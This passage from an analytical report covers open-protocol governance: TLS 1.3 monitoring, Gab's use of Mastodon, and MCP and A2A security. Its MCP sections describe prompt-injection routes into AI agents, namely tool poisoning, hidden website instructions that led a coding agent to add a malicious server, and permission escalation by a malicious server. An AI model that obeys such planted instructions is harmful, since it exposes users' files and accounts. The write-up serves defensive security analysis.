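The dispute was therefore more about whether a protocol that everyone uses should include a way for banks to inspect their own traffic than about whether banks may inspect it. The IETF's case seems stronger, because a bank has other ways to read messages that arrive at its own servers, and an ordinary user can't check who else holds a key.

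### The ETSI variant

Others could write such a standard even if the IETF refused to. In late 2018 ETSI, a European standards body, published a variant of TLS 1.3 for data centres, known first as eTLS and later as Enterprise Transport Security. It uses Krawczyk's workaround, in which the server keeps one Diffie–Hellman key for a period and shares it with monitoring devices. Ordinary TLS 1.3 clients can connect to such a server without changes.

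That compatibility was convenient for companies, but it also meant that a client might not notice it had lost forward secrecy. The IETF also objected to the original name because it suggested that the variant was a form of TLS, and ETSI changed it. In 2019 the protocol got its own entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, for its lack of per-session forward secrecy, which ETSI had deliberately left out.

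Reusing keys has other dangers. *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2 and DTLS 1.2* (Aviram, 2026) describes attacks on TLS 1.2 that exploit reused Diffie–Hellman keys to uncover a connection's secrets. Careful programmers can prevent these attacks, but many implementations have failed to. The document, which the IETF published in July 2026, also deprecates RSA key exchange in TLS 1.2, so companies that stayed on the older version to keep their monitoring are losing the standard's support for it.

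### NIST's methods, and what moved to the endpoints

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) looked for ways to monitor TLS 1.3 without changing the protocol. Souppaya and colleagues list four options: better logging at the endpoints, sharing keys, devices that sit in the middle of the connection, and tools that analyse traffic without decrypting it. To limit changes to companies' networks, NIST concentrated on keys and devices in the middle. NIST's *Build Implementation* describes three methods that it tried in a laboratory:

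| Method | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded-lifetime keys | A central system issues the server with a Diffie–Hellman key pair for a limited period and shares it with the device that decrypts traffic | Whoever has the key can read every session from that period |
| Exported session keys | Software on the server copies each session key as the server creates it and sends it to the decryption device | The number of keys to store grows in step with the traffic |
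| Break and inspect | A device in the middle holds separate TLS connections with the client and the server, and reads the traffic as it passes between them | The device needs the server's private keys |

The bounded-lifetime method closely resembles the ETSI variant. It also depends on a difference in definitions, since its keys count as ephemeral (temporary) under RFC 8446 but static under NIST's own rules.

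Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025), who included staff of JPMorgan Chase and US Bank, published the final guide in September 2025. NIST concluded in its announcement, *Now Available*, that companies could get the visibility they needed while using TLS 1.3. Kennedy had dismissed two of the three methods in 2016, so the banks' warning that TLS 1.3 would leave them without workable options looks overstated. The complaint about cost has held up better, because a laboratory test does not show what the methods would cost a large bank, and NIST itself warns that the volume of exported keys can be very large.

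Inspection thus moved only partly to the endpoints. Much of the decryption still happens on the network, but a server now has to accept a key from the company or provide one. With agents, inspection could move entirely to the endpoints. The traveller's assistant can log every message it exchanges with the hotel's booking agent, whether as encrypted text or as GibberLink's tones, so no network operator has to read them.

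However, NIST's methods are for use within a single company, because they assume that people have learned of the monitoring in some other way. They would not help a regulator who wanted to observe traffic between thousands of unrelated agents. Kennedy's point about supervised employees applies more strongly to agents, since the party under suspicion may control the endpoint, as when a hotel that cheats guests can alter its own logs.

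### Gab moves to Mastodon

Gab presented itself as a free speech network and had very few rules on content. In October 2018, a gunman killed 11 people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh, and Vice reported a link between Gab and the suspect. Gab had by then lost its web host, GoDaddy, and access to PayPal, and Apple and Google had banned its app from their stores.

Mastodon gave Gab a way around the app bans. Anyone can run a Mastodon server with its own users and rules, and the servers exchange posts through an open protocol called ActivityPub, forming a network known as the "fediverse". Independent developers make the mobile apps, and users of any compatible server can log in to them. In its announcement, quoted in *Gab Will Become a Mastodon Fork* (2019), Gab said its users would be able to use dozens of existing apps "whether Apple and Google like it or not". Gab switched to Mastodon's software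 on 4 July 2019 and immediately became the largest site running it, with more than twice as many users as the next largest.

Mastodon's founder had created it partly as a refuge from the abuse on Twitter, and its developers were appalled by Gab's use of it. But they had released the code under version 3 of the Affero GPL, a licence that covers modified software used over a network. Rochko (2019), in *Gab switches to Mastodon's code*, acknowledged that by choosing this licence they "gave up the ability to choose who can and cannot use our software". They could not revoke Gab's rights over its politics and could only insist that it keep the same licence and publish its changes.

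### Who refused to connect

The developers could still choose whom to deal with. They blocked Gab on mastodon.social, the server they ran, and their website listed only servers that committed to moderating racism, sexism and transphobia. Mastodon (2019) also reported that most servers in the fediverse were already blocking Gab. When a server blocks another, its users no longer see posts from the blocked server. Two apps, Tusky for Android and Toot! for the iPhone, prevented people from logging in to Gab.

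No central authority could order any of this. Each server's operator decided separately, and many already had rules against the sort of content Gab allowed. The open source app store F-Droid, which also faced a dispute over Gab, noted in its *Public Statement on Neutrality of Free Software* (2019) that the clear majority of servers prohibited racism, abuse and violent nationalist propaganda. In mid-July, Techdirt's *Gab, Mastodon And The Challenges Of Content Moderation* (2019) judged that the federated model had proved "somewhat resilient so far".

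The blocks cut Gab off from much of the fediverse's audience and from two of the apps it had hoped to use, but did not affect its servers, its existing users or its copy of the code. Tusky is itself open source, so anyone could build a version without the block. Gab boasted to Vice that it was now "unstoppable", and it did survive. According to Surf Wiki, Gab later added email, video, advertising and other services, and was among the platforms people used to plan the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

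The licence later proved useful for a narrower purpose, getting Gab to share its current code. In early 2021 Gab suffered a data breach. Rochko thinks the likely causes were Gab's own changes to the code and its failure to adopt important security fixes from Mastodon. Gab then replaced its public code with a password-protected archive and provided the password. It did not update the archive for seven months, although its site was visibly changing. On 21 October 2021, Mastodon's lawyers sent a letter accusing Gab of breaching the licence, and Gab updated the archive the same day.

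The five questions have these answers for the two disputes:

| | TLS 1.3 | Mastodon and Gab |
|---|---|---|
| What did the publisher open? | The specification | The server software |
| Who could inspect it? | Anyone could read the specification, but only the two ends could read the traffic unless one of them shared keys | Anyone could read Mastodon's code, and Gab's too when Gab published it |
| Who could deploy it? | Anyone | Anyone who accepted the licence |
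| Who could fix or withdraw it? | The IETF could revise the standard but could not prevent variants | Mastodon could publish fixes, but Gab had to install them |
| What stayed hidden? | The content of messages, but not their timing or volume | Gab's changes to the code for much of 2021 |

### When refusal works

A refusal to connect hurts a deployer only to the extent that the deployer needs other people's systems. Gab's users could talk to each other on Gab's own servers, so isolation harmed them fairly little. A fraudulent booking agent has no income unless travellers' assistants deal with it, so the fraud would probably fail if most assistants refused, even though the swindler could keep running the software. Refusal would barely affect a group of agents that communicate only among themselves.

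Refusing someone also requires being able to identify them. Gab used a well-known name and wanted publicity, so operators could add its domains to a blocklist. A swindler would avoid attention and could register a new domain for a few euros each time an old one was blocked. Signed identities, like those in the Agent Network Protocol, would let assistants recognise an agent they had already blocked, but not one that had come back with a new key.

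## The Model Context Protocol: what outsiders found and who fixed it

Mastodon's server operators could block Gab because everyone knew who Gab was, but people who add a tool to an AI assistant often know far less about its author. Anyone can publish a program that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to offer tools, such as access to email accounts, databases or booking systems. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's main SDKs almost half a billion times a month, according to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Outside researchers have found many flaws in software built on MCP, but they and the maintainers disagree about who should fix some of them.

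### How a tool call works

An MCP connection has three parts, as Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, explains. The host is the AI application that a person uses, such as a chat assistant. The server is a program that offers tools. The client is a connector inside the host that exchanges messages with the server. If the traveller's assistant has a hotel search server, a request for a room in Lisbon goes through these steps:

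1. The client sends a "tools/list" request. The server replies with its tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a definition of the inputs it accepts. One tool might be "search_rooms", with fields for the city, the dates and the highest price.
2. The host adds the descriptions to the text that its language model reads.
3. The model judges that "search_rooms" suits the traveller's request and fills in the fields.
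4. The client sends a "tools/call" request with the tool's name and those values. The server runs its own code, which might query a database of free rooms.
5. The server returns the result, and the host adds it to the model's text. The model then answers the traveller or calls another tool.

The messages are in JSON, a text format with labelled fields, so a person can read them without the kind of decoder GibberLink needs. But the messages don't show the traveller what else the server's code does with the request. The descriptions are also a risk, because the model treats them as trustworthy. A dishonest server can hide instructions to the model in a description, an attack researchers call tool poisoning.

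### Local and remote servers

A local server is a program that the host starts on the user's computer. The two communicate through standard input and output (stdio), the channels that programs on one machine use to exchange text. Nobody can reach a local server over the network, but it runs with the user's permissions and can usually open the same files the user can. A remote server runs on someone else's computer, and the client reaches it over the web. It has no direct access to the user's files, but anyone on the internet can call it unless it checks who is calling.

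Users of a local open source server can read their copy of the code before running it. But with a remote server, they have to trust that the operator is running the code it published, and the operator can change that code at any time.

### OX Security's disclosure

To start a local server, a host runs a command, which it typically reads from a configuration file. In April 2026 OX Security, which sells software security products, reported in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* that MCP's official SDKs run whatever command they receive without first checking that it starts an MCP server. If it starts something else, the SDK returns an error, but only after the command has run.

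This is harmless when the product's developer writes the command, but if the product lets a stranger supply it, the stranger can run any program on the product's machine. OX's researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an open source tool with a feature for configuring custom local servers, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. They then found the same pattern elsewhere, ran commands on six live services with paying customers, and made more than 30 disclosures to the makers of affected software.

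The products were vulnerable in different ways. LangFlow, an open source framework that IBM owns, let people configure servers without logging in. Its makers intended it for local use, but OX found 915 copies on the public internet. Windsurf, a coding tool, let its AI agent edit the configuration file, so hidden instructions on a website could lead the agent to add a malicious server. As a safeguard, Flowise permitted only certain commands, but OX got past that filter because one of the permitted programs can run other programs.

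The researchers also submitted a proof-of-concept malicious server to 11 MCP registries, the directories where people look for servers, and nine accepted it.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* lists flaws in ten dependent products, nine of them critical. Three products (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT) had patches, six were marked "reported", and one had only a warning. LangFlow's maintainers took from 11 January to 18 March 2026 to acknowledge OX's report directly.

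### What OX counted and what it estimated

OX's most quoted figures are 150 million downloads, 7,000 public servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. None of them counts systems OX broke into. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that sides with OX, attributes 73 million of the downloads to MCP's Python SDK, 57 million to LiteLLM and 22 million to FastMCP. One installation can count twice because LiteLLM and FastMCP build on the SDK, and automated systems download the same package repeatedly. The total also includes products that run only commands their developers wrote, which strangers cannot misuse in this way.

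The 7,000 figure is firmer than the 200,000. According to the same post, OX found 7,374 servers using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The 200,000 is an estimate, and "up to" makes it an upper limit. Smimite, who audited an MCP server in response to the disclosure, called the disclosure well reported but found the technical problem narrower than the headline implied. The best evidence is the six live services and the flaws with CVE numbers, which show that the mistake occurs in real products but not how common it is.

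### The "by design" dispute

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. Anthropic replied that running the command was an explicit part of how local servers work, that "this design does represent a secure default", and that developers were responsible for checking the input. LangChain, FastMCP and Cursor, whose products use MCP, gave similar answers, while Google called the behaviour of its coding tool a known issue that it did not plan to fix soon. Anthropic later updated its security documentation to advise caution with local servers but did not change the code.

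Much of Anthropic's reply holds up, because the function is meant to start programs. In *If "stdio" is a Vulnerability, So Is "git clone"*, Hirschberg (2026), the technology chief of another security company, points out that Git, npm, Jupyter and VS Code have run commands from files for years. This is an argument about marginal risk, since a developer's computer already has many files that can start programs and MCP adds one more. Hirschberg ranks MCP's safeguards in the middle. Coding tools usually ask the user to approve each server, whereas some older tools run commands from a folder without asking.

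A software developer commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* also objected that if the SDK restricted the command that starts a server, the publisher of a malicious server could move the harmful code into the server program, which they also control. That seems right for the registries, where the remedy is to vet the servers. The objection does not apply to LangFlow, where the attacker had no program on the machine until the command ran.

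OX's case is stronger when it comes to defaults. Ten products made much the same mistake, which suggests that the SDK makes it an easy one to make. OX proposed four changes, and Anthropic declined them all:

- start servers only from a prepared manifest, a file that declares in advance what will run
- block high-risk commands by default
- make developers switch on a "dangerous mode" before their product can run commands that they have not fixed in advance
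- have marketplaces require manifests signed by a developer whose identity they have verified

The Flowise case is a problem for both sides. The flyingpenguin post cites it as proof that leaving the checks to developers fails, since Flowise did check and its filter still failed. But that filter was a list of permitted commands, and a similar list inside the SDK could have failed in the same way.

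The "dangerous mode" switch looks like the most useful of the four proposals. It would not have blocked any attack by itself, but a developer who had to write "allow unsafe command execution" beside a field that strangers could fill in would probably have noticed the problem. Existing products would have needed a small change. Anthropic was right that the function worked as intended, but that is a weak reason for refusing to add a warning.

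Hirschberg also accepts that agents add a risk. The older tools rely on a person reading the configuration file before anything runs, but an agent that has read a malicious web page can write the file itself. Hirschberg prefers the approach of direnv, a developer tool that asks for approval again whenever a file's contents change.

Anthropic still maintains the SDKs, although a foundation now hosts the protocol. Because the code is open source, the developers of any product could add OX's switch to their own copy, but only the maintainers could change the default for everyone.

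### Surveys of published servers

OX's April disclosure concerned how hosts start servers. The servers themselves are a separate problem, and nobody knows exactly how many there are. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) cites a scan by the company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet in late April 2026. Padilla cites a Censys figure of more than 21,000 by May.

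*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) is the largest survey of the official registry. Kraishan downloaded all 21,643 entries in August 2026 and obtained source code for 14,353 of the servers. A scanner searched the code for 31 patterns that suggest one of eight kinds of weakness, and 11.1% of the servers had at least one high-severity finding.

Scanners of this kind raise many false alarms, so Kraishan checked a sample of findings by hand. The share that turned out to be real is the scanner's precision, which gives a corrected estimate for each kind of weakness:

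corrected share = (servers flagged ÷ servers scanned) × precision

The most common weakness was accepting network connections without proper checks. The scanner flagged 1,373 servers (9.57%) for this. Kraishan checked 42 of these findings and 30 were real, which lowers the estimate to 6.83%. The scanner also flagged 152 servers (1.06%) for passing outside input to the operating system as a command. Only 7 of the 42 findings checked for this weakness were real, which lowers the estimate to 0.18%. For all high-severity weaknesses together, the estimate falls from 11.1% to about 7.6%. One person did all the checking, and the scanner cannot determine whether an attacker could exploit a weakness.

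Most of the problems came from careless default settings. Kraishan found no tool poisoning, although it is the most discussed attack specific to MCP. The scanner would miss cleverly disguised instructions, but the crude kind that researchers have demonstrated seems to be very rare in the registry.

Other surveys give very different totals. Hasan and colleagues, whom Kraishan cites, analysed the code of 1,899 open source servers and found general vulnerabilities in 7.2%. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) flagged potential vulnerabilities in 2,818 (66%) of the 4,292 servers it analysed from nine registries. The samples differ, but a gap that large probably comes more from what each scanner looks for and how readily it flags a problem. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many servers an attacker could break into.

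Padilla tested running servers instead of reading code. In July 2026 he confirmed 640 on the internet and tested 414, in which he found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. Some let an attacker run database queries through a server or make it send requests into its operator's private network. He also found that 91.8% of the tested servers did not use OAuth, the usual standard for controlling access. That figure overstates the danger, since a server that offers only public information, such as weather forecasts, may not need a login. The disappearance of servers is more troubling for anyone trying to inspect the ecosystem, since 41.6% of those in one round of tests were gone three days later.

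Confirmed flaws with CVE numbers are much rarer. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started from 119 CVE records and found that only 24 concerned MCP as of February 2026. Most were high or critical severity, and they affected servers, clients and SDKs. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) later collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. These counts are almost certainly too low, because a flaw gets a CVE number only after someone finds and reports it.

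### OX's September study

OX followed up in September 2026 with a study of 15,465 servers from three public registries. Muncaster (2026), in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, reports that nearly 16% of the 5,095 different hostnames (the internet addresses of remote servers) OX examined led to machines outside the US, including some in Russia and China. A foreign location is not a flaw in itself, and a European company might prefer one. But MCP has no way to state a server's location, so a company that must keep data in one country has to check by other means.

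More than 2% of the hostnames (at least 100) no longer led to a server, and some were for sale. Anyone who bought one could impersonate the original server, and assistants that still had the old address would connect to the impostor.

OX also tested permissions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the older model Haiku 3.5. A malicious server asked to read a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested a sensitive file and got it without a second permission prompt. Anthropic again replied that this was the documented behaviour, and added that the model's ability to spot malicious content was not a security boundary. But a user approving a request for one harmless file could easily think the permission covered only that file, even though the label says "always".

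### A server that turned malicious

The traveller might check a server carefully before installing it and still be unsafe a week later. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version in Kraishan's survey, 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifier. In 370 cases, the same registry name began pointing to a different host. Most of these moves were surely routine, but neither the registry nor the user's client can distinguish a move from a takeover. The registry does not record the definitions of a server's tools, so it cannot show when they change.

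In September 2025 one such change was an attack. Postmark, an email delivery service, publishes an open source MCP server that lets AI assistants send email. A developer with no connection to the company copied its code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. According to Koi, the security company that exposed the attack, the first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line, which sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September. By 26 September OSV, a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, had listed the package as *MAL-2025-47604* (2025).

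Koi estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails leaked each day, but calls this a guess. The estimate assumes that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, that these represented 300 organisations, and that each organisation accounted for 10 to 50 emails a day. The malicious line of code is well documented, but the number of victims is unknown.

Openness helped both the attacker and Koi. The attacker got a working product for free because Postmark had published its code, and Koi could find the added line because the package's code was readable. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but each copy already installed kept sending emails to the attacker until its user deleted it.

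Kraishan's scanner would probably have missed this server. None of its eight categories covers a tool that secretly copies its output to a third party, and the scanner would not have counted a new version with the same name and description as a change.

### Scanners and gateways

Outsiders have used MCP's public specification to build scanners, which can send a server the same "tools/list" request that an assistant would. Padilla's open-source scanner, Corvus, has 34 tests, 21 of which interact with a running server. Koi says its commercial system flagged postmark-mcp when the suspicious version appeared.

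AI scanners raise false alarms too. For *Hunt Them All*, the security company Trend Micro had an AI agent examine the code of 19,000 servers, and it reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent removed the obvious hallucinations, which left just over 15,000. An agent running on a different model then checked a random sample of 2,287 and upheld only 438, or 19%. People reviewed those 438 by hand. Maintainers who received all 17,558 reports would have spent most of their time on problems that did not exist.

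Users who cannot run a scanner have little else by which to judge a server's safety. Kraishan found almost no relation between a server's popularity and its flaws. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* analyzed 9,695 servers and found that those with a verification badge averaged nearly as many security issues as those without.

A gateway is a checkpoint through which a company routes its agents' calls to servers, so that one set of rules applies to all of them. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) describes Microsoft's advice that a gateway should reject any call without valid credentials. Microsoft also advises the company to keep a copy of each approved tool definition and raise an alarm if the definition changes. Since July 2026, MCP has required remote calls to carry the tool's name in a header, the outer part of a web request, so a gateway can apply its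 rules without reading the rest of the message.

Gateways give companies some of what the banks wanted from TLS. They don't weaken the encryption, because the company's own agents send their messages to the gateway. But messages between a host and a local server on the same machine don't pass through a network gateway. Even a gateway that inspected every call to postmark-mcp would have detected nothing wrong, because the assistant asked the tool to send an email, the tool reported success, and the theft happened inside the server's code. Partly for this reason, InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* argues that companies need controls beyond the gateway, such as limits on what a server can do while it runs.

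### How the authorization rules changed

MCP had no authorization rules when Anthropic released it, so each developer had to decide how a server should check who was calling. The maintainers have since built a system around OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The person logs in at an authorization server, which gives the program a token. The program then presents the token with each request. Dhamsania traces the changes through the five versions of the specification:

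| Version | Change to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No rules |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Clients must state which server a token is for |
| November 2025 | A new way for clients to identify themselves, alongside the old one |
| July 2026 | Deprecation of the old method, and a check on which authorization server has replied |

The June 2025 change deals with malicious servers that try to obtain tokens for other services. Suppose the traveller's assistant uses a calendar server and a hotel search server. If each token works at only one server, a malicious hotel server cannot use the token it receives to read the calendar.

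The next change arose because MCP clients often connect to a server for the first time while someone is using them. Traditionally, a developer registered an application with a service in advance and got an identifier. MCP at first let each copy of an application register itself, which could leave a service with thousands of records for one program. McDaniel's *AGNTCon + MCPCon 2026* summarises the replacement, which Aaron Parecki of the identity company Okta presented at a conference on agent protocols. The application's identifier is now a web address, where anyone can read what the application is and who operates it.

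The July 2026 check prevents a mix-up between authorization servers, in which an attacker's server gets a login code that an honest one issued. The reply now names the server that sent it, and the client compares that name with the one it expected. According to the official changelog, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients must check the name if it is there, but authorization servers only "should" include it, so the protection depends on both the server and the client.

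The same revision removed sessions, the continuous connections in which a server remembered a client between calls. Each request now stands alone, so any copy of a server can answer it, which makes large services easier to run. If a server needs to remember something, such as a half-finished booking, it gives the model a short string called a handle, which the model sends back with the next call. Kale warns that anyone who can read the handle or insert one into the conversation could take over the booking. To prevent this, developers now have to make the server check on every request that the handle belongs to the caller.

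### Why old servers lag behind

A new version of the specification does not change servers that are already running. Operators have to install a new SDK and often rewrite some code, particularly if their server relied on sessions. They also have little pressure to hurry, because the maintainers now promise to keep features working for at least 12 months after deprecating them, and the old registration method still works with services that have not adopted the new one. Authorization remains optional, as Padilla notes, so a server with no login can still conform to the specification.

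Kraishan's survey suggests that this delay is associated with weaker security. MCP deprecated its original method of connecting to remote servers in March 2025, but 308 of the surveyed servers still listed it 17 months later. Of these, 44.2% had a high-severity finding, compared with 12.3% of servers using the newer method. The old method is more likely a sign of unmaintained code than the cause of the flaws.

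The new rules also leave a common weakness unaddressed, because they govern how a client gains access to a server but not how the server stores its keys to other services. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) found that 88% of more than 5,200 open source servers needed credentials, and that 53% relied on long-lived ones such as API keys, which are passwords for programs. Skverer's employer sells protection for such credentials, but the finding is consistent with the others.

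### The maintainers' targets

At the same conference, Den Delimarsky of Anthropic, MCP's lead maintainer, said the project aims to assess critical security reports in two days and fix the flaws in seven. The maintainers are also writing conformance tests for the SDKs.

Those targets are demanding, and far shorter than the 66 days LangFlow took to acknowledge OX's report. But they don't show how quickly the project has responded in practice, and they cover only its own code, not the thousands of servers that other people publish. They also would not have settled the April dispute, because the response time is counted only from when the maintainers agree that something is a flaw.

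The five questions have these answers for the protocol and for the malicious server:

| | MCP's specification and SDKs | postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|
| What did the publisher open? | The specification and the SDKs' code | A package with readable code, mostly copied from Postmark |
| Who could inspect it? | Anyone, and OX did | Anyone who downloaded it, and Koi did |
| Who could deploy it? | Anyone | Anyone |
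| Who could fix or withdraw it? | The maintainers could change the SDKs, but each product had to update or add its own checks | The developer could delete it from npm, but only users could remove installed copies |
| What stayed hidden? | Which products let strangers supply commands, until OX tested them | The copying of emails, from anyone who did not read the new version |

### The missing standard for logs

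Suppose the traveller's assistant cancels the Lisbon booking by mistake. To find out why, someone would need to know which agent made the call, what it sent, what the server replied and who had approved the call. MCP does not require anyone to record this. In September 2026, Duraphe wrote in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that the latest version of MCP lets companies control centrally which agents may use which systems, but has no built-in standard for tracing or logging what the agents do.

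MCP had a feature called Logging, through which a server could send the client messages about its work, but the July 2026 revision deprecated it. The changelog advises developers of local servers to write their logs to the standard error channel, an ordinary output for diagnostic messages. The other replacement it recommends is OpenTelemetry, a general open standard for monitoring software. The changelog also documents how a request can carry a trace identifier. If the assistant, the gateway and the hotel's server all record the same identifier, an investigator can match their log entries.

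This is a sensible use of an existing standard, and the old feature was never a full audit trail. But a trace identifier only links records that someone chose to keep. MCP does not specify which events to record, how long to keep them or how to protect them from tampering, even for companies legally required to keep logs. A complete log on the assistant's side would show what the server received and returned, but not what it did in between.

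Even a complete log might not identify the agent responsible. If a company's agents all use one shared account, the hotel's records will show only the account. Delimarsky described new methods that would preserve an agent's identity as its request passes through a company's platform to an MCP server. According to API Evangelist's *The MCP Roadmap Is An API Roadmap* (2026), agent identity is part of one of the five priorities in the maintainers' August 2026 roadmap. Logging is not named as one of the five, although WorkOS, which sells login systems, lists the lack of standard audit trails among the main obstacles for businesses that use MCP at scale.

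## The Agent2Agent protocol: public rules for agents whose workings stay private

Even a complete log of an MCP tool call doesn't show what the server did with the request. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) leaves out this information by design. One agent uses A2A to hand work to another, often at a different company, and both can keep their workings private even though the protocol's rules are public. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "Opaque Execution" as one of its guiding principles, meaning that agents cooperate based on what they declare and exchange, "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations".

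A single system often uses both protocols. The Lisbon hotel's agent might use MCP to look up free rooms in a database and A2A to order a taxi from another company's agent.

### Why the agents stay opaque

IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* gives data privacy and intellectual property as reasons for keeping an agent's workings private. A mapping firm that has spent years improving its routing software would probably not join a network that required it to reveal how it works. Its agent's memory may also contain other customers' journeys.

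Security is another reason to keep agents opaque. According to Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, opaque agents do not give each other direct access to their memory, tools or resources, which suits the way companies already protect their web services. A criminal who took over the hotel's agent could send false requests to the mapping firm's agent, but could not read its memory or run its tools directly. Opacity is also convenient because, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)* points out, companies can connect agents built on different frameworks without sharing how they work.

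These are good reasons for hiding passwords and customers' data, but weaker reasons for hiding an agent's instructions from someone investigating a complaint. By Kerckhoffs's principle, an agent's security should not depend on keeping its design secret, and a firm can show its instructions to an investigator without showing them to competitors. Opacity can also harm privacy. It protects the data the mapping firm holds but prevents a hotel guest from finding out where the firm sent her address.

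A2A lets firms keep their agents' workings private but does not require them to. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol* page describes the agents as "potentially opaque", and a firm that published its agent's code and instructions would still conform to the protocol.

### Cards, tasks, messages and artifacts

Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces the protocol to four objects:

- An Agent Card is a public file that describes an agent: its name, its skills, where to reach it and how to log in. Clients usually look for it at a fixed path on the owner's website.
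- A task is a unit of work. It has its own identifier and a current state, and it may have a history of messages.
- A message is one turn in the conversation, and can contain text, files or structured data.
- An artifact is what the task produces, such as a map or a report.

The agent that makes the request is the client, and the agent that does the work is the remote agent. For a simple request, the remote agent may skip the task and send back a single message. Otherwise it opens a task, which can be in any of nine states:

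| Type | States | What the client can do |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Submitted, working | Wait, follow the updates or ask to cancel, though the request may fail |
| Interrupted | Input required, authorization required | Answer, negotiate or refuse |
| Final | Completed, failed, canceled, rejected | Read the result, but send no more messages to the task |
| Unknown | Unspecified | Ask again later |

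The states show the client how far the work has progressed, but very little about how the remote agent is doing it. The history doesn't reliably show this either, because the remote agent decides which messages to keep there. Under the specification, clients must not rely on finding an important message in the history unless the two sides have agreed on this "out-of-band", meaning outside the protocol.

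### One delegation, hop by hop

Ghumare illustrates A2A with a planner agent that requests a route from an outside vendor's agent it has never dealt with. Suppose the planner belongs to the Lisbon hotel, which wants to collect a guest from the airport, and the vendor is a mapping firm. The table lists what each company can see at each step and what an auditor could find out a few months later.

| Hop | The hotel | The mapping firm | A later auditor |
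|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The planner downloads the firm's Agent Card | The agent's name, skills and login method | A request for a public file | The card as it was that day, if the hotel saved a copy |
| 2. The planner sends "Airport to hotel, 9 a.m., no tolls" | The message | The message and the account that sent it | The message, if either company kept it |
| 3. The firm's agent opens a task | The task's identifier and state | The same | The same, if either company kept a record |
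| 4. The firm's agent works out the route, using its own tools and perhaps a third company's agent | The state "working" and any progress notes | Every step that its software records | Whatever the firm kept and agrees to hand over |
| 5. The firm's agent asks "Which terminal?" and the planner answers | The question and the answer | The same | Possibly nothing, if the firm's agent left them out of the history and neither company kept a log |
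| 6. The firm's agent delivers the route as an artifact | The route | The route and the data behind it | The route, if either company kept it, and the reasons for it only if the firm recorded them |

Now suppose the drive took 20 minutes longer than it should have and the guest missed a meeting. The firm's agent might have used old traffic data, or its model might have made a mistake. The firm might also have told the agent to send drivers past a petrol station that pays for the traffic. All three explanations could produce the same A2A messages. The auditor has to know what happened at hop 4, the one hop that A2A does not describe.

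Hop 4 also matters for the guest's privacy. If the firm's agent passes the hotel's request to a third company, the protocol doesn't require it to tell the hotel.

The other hops are easier to reconstruct, though the auditor still needs one company's help. Remote agents may show tasks only to clients with permission to see them, so an outsider cannot look them up, and the firm may already have deleted them. Google also notes that A2A messages do not include the identity of the user or client, which is sent in the web request's headers. A hotel that saved only the messages could not prove which account had sent them. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, version 1.0 lets a client request a list of its tasks. Previously, a client that lost a task's identifier also lost the work.

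### What a signed card proves

The publisher of an Agent Card can sign it digitally. The publisher first puts the card into a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order and no extra spaces, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. The publisher then computes the signature from those bytes with a private key. A client rebuilds the standard form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed even one word of the card, the check fails.

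A valid signature therefore proves that the card is unaltered and that the holder of a particular key signed it. Whether that holder is the mapping firm depends on where the client got the public key. The signature can include a web address for downloading the public key, so an impostor could sign a false card with a new key and link to that key. The client should accept the signature as the firm's only if the address is on the firm's own domain, or if the key is on a list the client already trusts.

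The signature doesn't prove that the agent behaves as the card describes. The firm writes its own list of skills, and it has a reason to exaggerate because other agents use that list to choose which agent to hire. Ghumare compares the examples on a card to "product copy". The firm can also replace the model behind the agent without changing the card, and the old signature will remain valid. If the fake postmark-mcp server had been an A2A agent, a client that knew Postmark's real key could have detected the impostor, but a signature would not have helped if Postmark itself had started copying emails.

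The specification allows publishers to sign their cards but does not require it. Its advice to clients is slightly inconsistent, since one passage recommends verifying at least one signature before trusting a card and another recommends verifying signatures only when they are present. A client that fetches an unsigned card from the publisher's website can still tell which domain it came from, because A2A requires encrypted connections for agents in production and the website's security certificate identifies the domain. Signatures are most useful when the client gets the card from somewhere other than the publisher's website, such as a registry.

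The public card may also be incomplete, because an agent can offer an extended card to clients that log in and can vary that card's contents by client. A researcher who collected every public card on the web would still not know what agents offer those clients.

### Six requirements for governance

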